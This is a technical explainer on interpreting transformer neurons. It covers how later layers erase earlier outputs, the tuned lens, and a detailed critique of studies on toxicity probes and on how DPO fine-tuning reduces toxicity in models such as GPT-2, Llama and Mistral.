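Later layers can also remove what an earlier component wrote, so the component's angle with a token direction can suggest a large effect that never reaches the prediction. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, using a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The component was an attention head in the first layer, not a neuron, but both add vectors to the residual stream.

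To track how much of the head's output survived, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the residual stream at some later point and $b$ is what the head wrote. If all of $b$ is still there and nothing else points the same way, the ratio is 1. If later components have cancelled it, the ratio is 0. In 300 samples of the model's training data, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell almost to 0 after the attention heads in the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 90% of the first head's output.

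Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads would write the opposite vector regardless of what the first head did. They subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads read, but left it in the residual stream. The six heads mostly stopped writing the opposite vector, and the ratio after the third layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12. So the six heads were responding to the first head's output and erasing it.

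Janiak and colleagues suggest that removing the first head's output frees up space in the residual stream. The second layer can use this output before the third layer removes it, so the first head may still be important even though little of its output reaches the end of the model.

The erasure distorts direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the token directions and leaves out what later layers do with that output. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely tokens.

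The researchers then looked for tokens that the first head appeared to promote, one of which was " bottom". They wrote a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", after which the model correctly ranks " bottom" first. Direct logit attribution attributed part of this prediction to the first head. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed, whereas those of four other heads that appeared to promote " bottom" changed a lot. The first head was adding something aligned with " bottom" regardless of the text, so it can't have been using the prompt to predict the token.

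This is one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. The OPT neurons that respond to a word and then write against it suggest that erasure isn't limited to attention heads. For a neuron in an early layer, measuring the projection ratio after each later layer is a useful check. If the ratio falls towards zero well before the final layer, the neuron's direct effect on the logits is mostly cancelled, even if its output weights closely match a token direction.

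### At which depths a token angle is a fair first guess

Even if nothing erases a neuron's output, a direction can represent something different in an early layer than in the final one. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. For each layer, they trained a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ to translate the layer's state $x$ into $Ax + b$. The training aimed to make the prediction decoded from $Ax + b$, using the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The logit lens is the special case where $A$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the translated states predicted the final output better than untranslated ones, so early states contain information about the prediction that the unembedding can't decode directly.

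The translation can completely change a neuron's angle with a token direction. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, a neuron's output weights are $(1, 0)$ and a token's direction is $(0, 1)$. The cosine is zero. If the tuned lens for that layer swaps the two entries, the translated output weights are $(0, 1)$ and the cosine is 1. The translated angle is often a better guide to what an early neuron contributes, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to predict the final output from whole states, so it can use any pattern that tends to accompany a certain prediction, whether or not the neuron causes that prediction.

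In the last layer, the token angle gives a good first estimate of which logits a neuron changes, once we know the sign of its activation. Only the normalisation can make this estimate wrong, and it may do so when the neuron has large weights and an unusually flat vocabulary projection.

From about two-thirds of the way through a model to the second-last layer, the angle still gives a fair guess at a neuron's effect on the output. In the 2020 study by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, the tokens best aligned with a neuron's output weights began to match the words that followed its triggering inputs at layer 11 of 16. In Lad and colleagues' survey, prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth. These results show only that weights in these layers line up with the vocabulary, so confirming an individual neuron's effect still requires an intervention. Patching confirmed an effect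 on the output for the " an" neuron, in layer 31 of GPT-2 large's 36 layers.

In the middle layers, the angle is worth checking mainly for the minority of neurons that strongly single out a few tokens. In roughly the first third of the layers, it is a poor guide to a neuron's effect. Few neurons there have distinctive vocabulary projections, the logit lens often fails, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers has large total effects but almost no direct effects. For these early neurons, it makes more sense to compare the output weights with the input weights of later neurons and attention heads.

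## A concept direction tested: toxicity in fine-tuned models

The token " again" has its own row in the unembedding matrix, but toxicity does not. Before researchers can claim that a neuron promotes toxic language, they have to estimate a toxicity direction, and any error in the estimate affects every angle they measure against it. Since 2024, several groups have used the same kind of toxicity direction to explain how fine-tuning makes a model less toxic, and some have tested the explanation by changing activations.

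### Fitting the probe

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, estimated a toxicity direction for GPT-2 medium from a public collection of 561,808 comments, each with a label of toxic or non-toxic. They ran the model on the comments and averaged the last layer's residual stream over all positions, which gave one vector $\bar x$ per comment. They then fitted a linear probe, which has the general form

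$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p \cdot \bar x + b)}}$$

The vector $p$ is the toxicity direction. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but labelling every comment harmless could be almost as accurate. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, fitted a similar probe to 15,294 toxic and 144,277 harmless comments from the same collection, and a classifier that labelled all of those comments harmless would be right 90.4% of the time.

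Even a perfect probe might rely on something other than toxicity. Suppose toxic comments contain more insults than harmless ones and address the reader as "you" more often. The first coordinate measures insults, and the second measures direct address. If the average difference between the two groups is $(2, 1)$ and comments vary equally in every direction around their group's average, the best probe points along $(2, 1)$. A neuron with output weights $(0, 1)$ then has a cosine of 0.45 with the probe, although it has nothing to do with insults.

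Something like this seems to happen in practice. Li and colleagues ranked the neurons of mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, by their cosine with the probe. One of the top 100 has words for "girl" and "woman" in several languages among its best-aligned tokens, and another has "Obama", "politician" and "gender". These words aren't toxic, but they probably occur often in toxic comments.

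The direction also depends on which comments are used to train the probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained several probes on one layer of Gemma-3-1B, each with 500 comments from a different part of one dataset, and the probes had low cosines with each other. Small samples probably explain part of this, because many different vectors can separate 500 comments when the residual stream has more than 1,000 dimensions. A neuron that ranks as highly toxic with one probe might therefore rank much lower with another.

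Lee and colleagues checked that their direction affects the model's text. They ran GPT-2 medium on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations and subtracted a multiple of $p$ from the last layer's residual stream. The average toxicity score from an automatic grader fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.6.

So the probe direction is related to toxic output. But if the normalisation scale $s$ stays fixed, subtracting $\alpha p$ from the final state changes each token's logit by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot t)/s$, whatever the text. The tokens best aligned with $p$ are mostly swear words, so the subtraction works much like a fixed penalty on swearing. It would reduce toxicity even if the model never used $p$ to recognise toxic text.

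### Lower activations after fine-tuning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Write $r(y)$ for the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of continuation $y$ has grown since training began. DPO minimises

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(y_+)-r(y_-))}}$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred continuation, $y_-$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred continuation becomes three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, the loss falls to 0.589.

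Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia prompts. The preferred continuations were GPT-2's ordinary output. To produce the rejected ones, they shifted the model's internal states in directions that raised the probe's toxicity score. DPO trained the model against text that the probe had helped to produce, so changes along $p$ are less surprising than they would be if people had written the toxic text. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

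To find the neurons responsible for toxicity, the researchers selected the 128 whose output weights had the highest cosines with $p$. The output weights of one of these, neuron 770 in layer 19, align best with swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Subtracting a multiple of those weights from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305. After the prompt "You are such a piece of", the model's top prediction changed from a swear word to "work".

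DPO barely changed any of these neurons' weights. Every weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, so measuring the angle after training would not reveal DPO's effect. But the most toxic-aligned neurons activated less after training. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the residual stream away from the states that these neurons' input weights respond to.

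The shift comes from small changes in many earlier neurons. Most of those neurons' output weights moved opposite to the shift, but their activations were mostly slightly negative, so the changes contributed in the direction of the shift. If a neuron's output weights change by −0.01 along that direction and its activation is −0.1, the change adds 0.001 to the shift, and a thousand such neurons add 1. The cosines that Lee and colleagues report show the direction of these contributions but not how much of the shift they account for.

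This is good evidence that the aligned neurons can promote toxic words and that they are less active after DPO. It is weaker evidence that their reduced activation causes the fall in toxicity. The researchers averaged activations over 20 generated tokens, and a model that had become polite for some other reason would also generate text on which these neurons are less active. They also compared the two models' layer 19 states on each prompt. They found a consistent shift along with less activation of neuron 770, which is harder to explain this way. Neither comparison measures how much of the fall in toxicity depends on these neurons.

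### How much the aligned neurons account for

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this with activation patching. The team, which included Lee, trained four models with DPO and fitted a toxicity probe for each. They then changed only the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe in the original models, setting them to their average activations in the DPO versions. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different automatic grader on the same 1,199 prompts.

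| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| DPO model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

In GPT-2 medium, for example, patching the 256 neurons lowered the score by 0.080 and DPO lowered it by 0.335, so the neurons account for 23.9% of the reduction. A stricter selection kept only neurons with at least one toxic token among their ten best-aligned tokens. In GPT-2 medium, 59 neurons passed and accounted for 19.7% of the reduction. In each of the other models, between 3 and 14 passed and accounted for less than 2%.

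These results refute the claim that DPO works mainly by making a small set of toxic-aligned neurons less active, but not the claim that those neurons promote toxic words when they fire. The 256 patched neurons are 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, so their 23.9% share is far larger than their number alone would suggest. Patching 256 randomly chosen neurons in the same way would show how much of that share is due to alignment with the toxicity direction. The results are also consistent with Lee and colleagues' account of a shift spread over many earlier neurons, although the patching suggests that this shift doesn't act mainly through the most aligned ones.

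The shares depend heavily on the measure. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, an earlier version of the study, put the toxic neurons' share at 4.9%, measured by projection onto the probe. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, another earlier version, put it at 31.8%, measured by ablation. Projection counts only what a neuron writes along the probe, not what later layers do with it. Ablation can overstate the share because it removes more than DPO did. If DPO lowers a neuron's activation from 2 to 1.6, setting it to zero changes it five times as much.

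Patching with an average has a similar problem. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 95% of tokens and 10 on the other 5%, and DPO lowers the peaks to 6. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Fixing the activation at 0.3 on every token almost removes the peaks, whereas DPO lowered them by only 40%. For the 256 neurons, this bias probably makes the reported shares too high, so it doesn't weaken the case against the original explanation.

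### Four combinations of angle and activation

If the aligned neurons explain so little, the rest of the reduction must come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe fell during DPO:

$$\Delta_i = (a_i\,w_i - a_i'\,w_i') \cdot \frac{p}{\|p\|}$$

Here $a_i$ and $w_i$ are the neuron's average activation and output weights before DPO, and $a_i'$ and $w_i'$ are the same quantities afterwards. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model had a positive $\Delta_i$, meaning they wrote less along the toxicity direction after DPO, while the rest wrote more.

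The researchers grouped the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$ by the sign of the dot product between their output weights and the probe, and by the sign of their activation before DPO. The table gives one invented neuron from each group, with a dot product of 0.5 or −0.5 when the probe is scaled to length 1.

| Output weights | Dot product | Activation before and after | Contribution before and after |
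|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, positive activation | 0.5 | 2, then 1.6 | 1.0, then 0.8 |
| Aligned, negative activation | 0.5 | −0.10, then −0.14 | −0.05, then −0.07 |
| Anti-aligned, positive activation | −0.5 | 2, then 2.4 | −1.0, then −1.2 |
| Anti-aligned, negative activation | −0.5 | −0.14, then −0.10 | 0.07, then 0.05 |

The angle alone gives the wrong sign for the contributions of both neurons with negative activations, because a negative activation reverses the direction of the output weights. The aligned neuron was already subtracting from the toxicity direction before DPO. The anti-aligned neuron was adding to it, and DPO reduced the amount it added.

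This matters most in GPT-2 medium, where 87% of neurons have a negative average activation, although GELU keeps these activations small. In the other three models, about half of the neurons have a negative average. Yang and colleagues attribute all these percentages to smooth activation functions that let small negative values through. That explains the percentage in GPT-2 medium, but the other three models are gated, so the linear term can also make an activation negative.

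For gated neurons, the sign-flip symmetry predicts a share of one half, since training favours neither version of a neuron. The flip turns an aligned neuron with positive activation into an anti-aligned neuron with negative activation. The shares of the four groups, as percentages of all neurons with positive $\Delta_i$, closely fit this symmetry.

| | Aligned, positive | Anti-aligned, negative | Aligned, negative | Anti-aligned, positive |
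|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 6.9 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 29.8 | 20.3 | 20.2 |

In each gated model, the first two shares are almost equal, and so are the last two. It seems more accurate to divide these models' neurons into two groups: those that write towards toxicity less than before, and those that write against it more than before. In either group, chance in training determines whether a neuron's output weights point towards the probe or away from it.

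The symmetry also affects the test of the 256 neurons. Yang and colleagues chose those with the highest positive cosines, so in a gated model they missed neurons that point just as strongly away from the probe and promote toxicity when their activations are negative. They list several neurons of this kind from Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and the tokens closest to their sign-reversed output weights are swear words. If the missed neurons contribute as much as the chosen ones, the share of DPO's effect explained would roughly double, to about 6% in Llama, 5% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral, and most of the effect would still come from other neurons.

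### Patching 57,501 neurons

When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups in GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.139, below DPO's 0.210. In Mistral, the patched model was also less toxic than the DPO model, at 0.138 compared with 0.191. The patched models were slightly more toxic than the DPO models in Llama, at 0.278, and Gemma, at 0.260.

The patch can do better than DPO because it leaves out every neuron whose contribution to toxicity rose. As a check, the researchers patched only those neurons, and scores rose in all four models, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2.

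But the researchers chose the groups based on the result of DPO. If someone added a small random number to every activation in a model, about half of the changes would reduce the total along the probe. Patching in only that half would probably make the model less toxic, even though the random numbers had nothing to do with toxicity. Running this control with changes the same size as DPO's would show how much of the patching result is specific to DPO.

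Yang and colleagues observe that activations fell in the aligned groups and rose in the anti-aligned groups. The selection also guarantees this finding, since a positive $\Delta_i$ implies it when the output weights hardly change, as was the case here. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and the cosine with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004, and the researchers describe the changes as largely random.

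For most neurons in these groups, "aligned" means very little, because the sign of a cosine close to zero decides which of the four groups they fall into. In GPT-2 medium, the researchers also tried replacing the single probe with three perpendicular directions, for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of neurons pointed towards at least one direction and away from at least one other, and took this as a reason to keep the single probe. But a random vector would do the same 75% of the time, because three random signs all agree in only two of eight cases, so the typical neuron's relation to toxicity looks like chance.

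The patch supports the claim that lowering the total that tens of thousands of neurons write along the probe makes the model less toxic. In GPT-2 medium, the four groups contain 57,501 neurons, so the fall of 0.406 averages about 0.000007 per neuron. The result would look the same if some of these neurons had no effect on toxicity or increased it.

The effects of groups don't add up either. In Mistral, patching about 70,800 aligned neurons with positive activations lowered the score only from 0.507 to 0.502, while patching the 256 most aligned neurons, regardless of the sign of their activations, lowered it to 0.455. Yang and colleagues also added the four groups one at a time in a fixed order, so the drop after each step may depend on which groups were already patched.

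It is not entirely clear what the patch changed. Setting 57,501 neurons to fixed averages, as literally described, would freeze 58% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 medium on every text and would probably damage the model severely. But the model's log perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 3.08, although another measure of text quality fell from 0.193 to 0.170. The patch may instead have shifted each activation by the average difference and left its variation in place.

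An editing experiment in the same paper avoids choosing neurons with hindsight. The researchers didn't use the DPO model's activations at all. They took the 55% of neurons that ranked highest by cosine with the probe within each combination of signs, and changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. For the chosen neurons, the edit adds

$$-0.01 \sum_i |a_i|\,\text{sign}(w_i \cdot p)\,w_i$$

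to the residual stream. Every term has a negative dot product with $p$. In GPT-2 medium the toxicity score fell to 0.203, slightly below DPO's 0.210, and in Llama it fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO.

Changes this small can have a large effect because they all point the same way. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.1 or −0.1 along the probe, with random signs. Most of the contributions cancel, so their sum will typically be about 10 away from zero. Lowering each contribution by 0.001 lowers the sum by 10. The experiment is better evidence than the patch that the signs of the activation and the angle together predict whether a change will raise or lower toxicity. But it tests the direction across many neurons at once, so it doesn't establish what any one of them does.

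Yang and colleagues repeated the edit without a probe. They subtracted the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from that of five swear words, and used the difference as the direction. In GPT-2 medium this lowered the score to 0.282. Much of the probe's effect may therefore come from its alignment with swear words.

According to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO makes smaller changes to a model's internal states than a method designed to erase toxic representations, and spreads them over more tokens and layers.

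### Aligned neurons that rarely fire

Li and colleagues also checked activations before calling a neuron a source of toxicity. They took the 100 neurons in mGPT with the highest cosines with the probe and recorded their average activations over the 20 tokens after English prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Only 36 had a positive average, so the other 64 did not, on average, add toxicity on these prompts despite their high cosines.

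The researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the activation of each of the 36 active neurons while the model continued prompts in 17 languages. Average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Adding a positive amount to the activations of four neurons, all aligned with sexual words, made the model continue "I want to" with explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The researchers had chosen the neurons with an English probe and English prompts, so this is good evidence that the neurons' output weights affect related words in several languages.

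This result is weaker evidence that the 36 neurons were originally producing the toxicity. Subtracting $\gamma$ from a neuron's activation adds $-\gamma\,w$ to the residual stream, whatever the original activation was. Doing the same to the 64 inactive neurons would also push the state away from the toxicity direction, and might reduce toxicity just as much. Setting the 36 neurons' activations to zero would be a more direct test, because it would remove only what they were adding.

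This also explains why 36 neurons can have a large effect in Li and colleagues' study while 256 account for little in Yang and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues chose how far to push the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues used the changes that DPO had made. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned mGPT with DPO on Lee and colleagues' English pairs. The 36 neurons became less active across languages, and the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to the suppression of the 36 neurons, but given Yang and colleagues' result, that explanation needs a patching test in mGPT too.

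### Detecting toxic text and producing it

Other researchers select toxic neurons by when they fire and ignore their output weights. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) counts a neuron as toxic if the absolute difference between its average activations on toxic and neutral text is in the top 10% for its layer. This rule selects a tenth of every layer, even if the layer has no special role in toxicity. It also selects neurons that are less active on toxic text than on neutral text.

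Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* that such methods confuse detecting toxicity with generating it. To measure detection, they scored each neuron by the probability that it is more active on a random toxic text than on a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1, only 18.6% of neurons scored above 0.5 and 7.1% above 0.55, and they conclude that individual neurons are unreliable detectors. But a neuron that scores 0.3 separates the texts as well as one that scores 0.7, except that it tends to be less active on toxic text. Counting only high scores therefore understates how well neurons detect toxicity.

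Switching off neurons that respond to toxic text can badly damage a model. When Shaik and colleagues set neurons chosen this way to zero in LLaMA-2, the share of toxic output fell from 11.1% to zero, but perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 43,000. The fall in toxicity means little, because incoherent text contains few insults.

Their alternative was to change the unembedding matrix. They used singular value decomposition to split it into perpendicular directions, found those along which the final state differed most between toxic and harmless output, and reduced the matrix's response to them. Toxic output in LLaMA-2 fell to 4.7% and perplexity rose to 9.8, a much better trade-off. But the paper's "generation experts" are directions in this matrix, so the result doesn't identify any neurons that generate toxicity. The edit also can't affect detection inside the model, because it leaves every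 earlier activation unchanged on a given text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate neurons detect and generate toxicity.

A single neuron's input and output weights can also point in opposite directions, as in the OPT neuron that fires on "weather" and writes against it. A neuron could fire on insults and lower the logits of swear words, perhaps because a calm reply often follows. A method based on activations would probably label this neuron toxic, and switching it off would make the model swear more.
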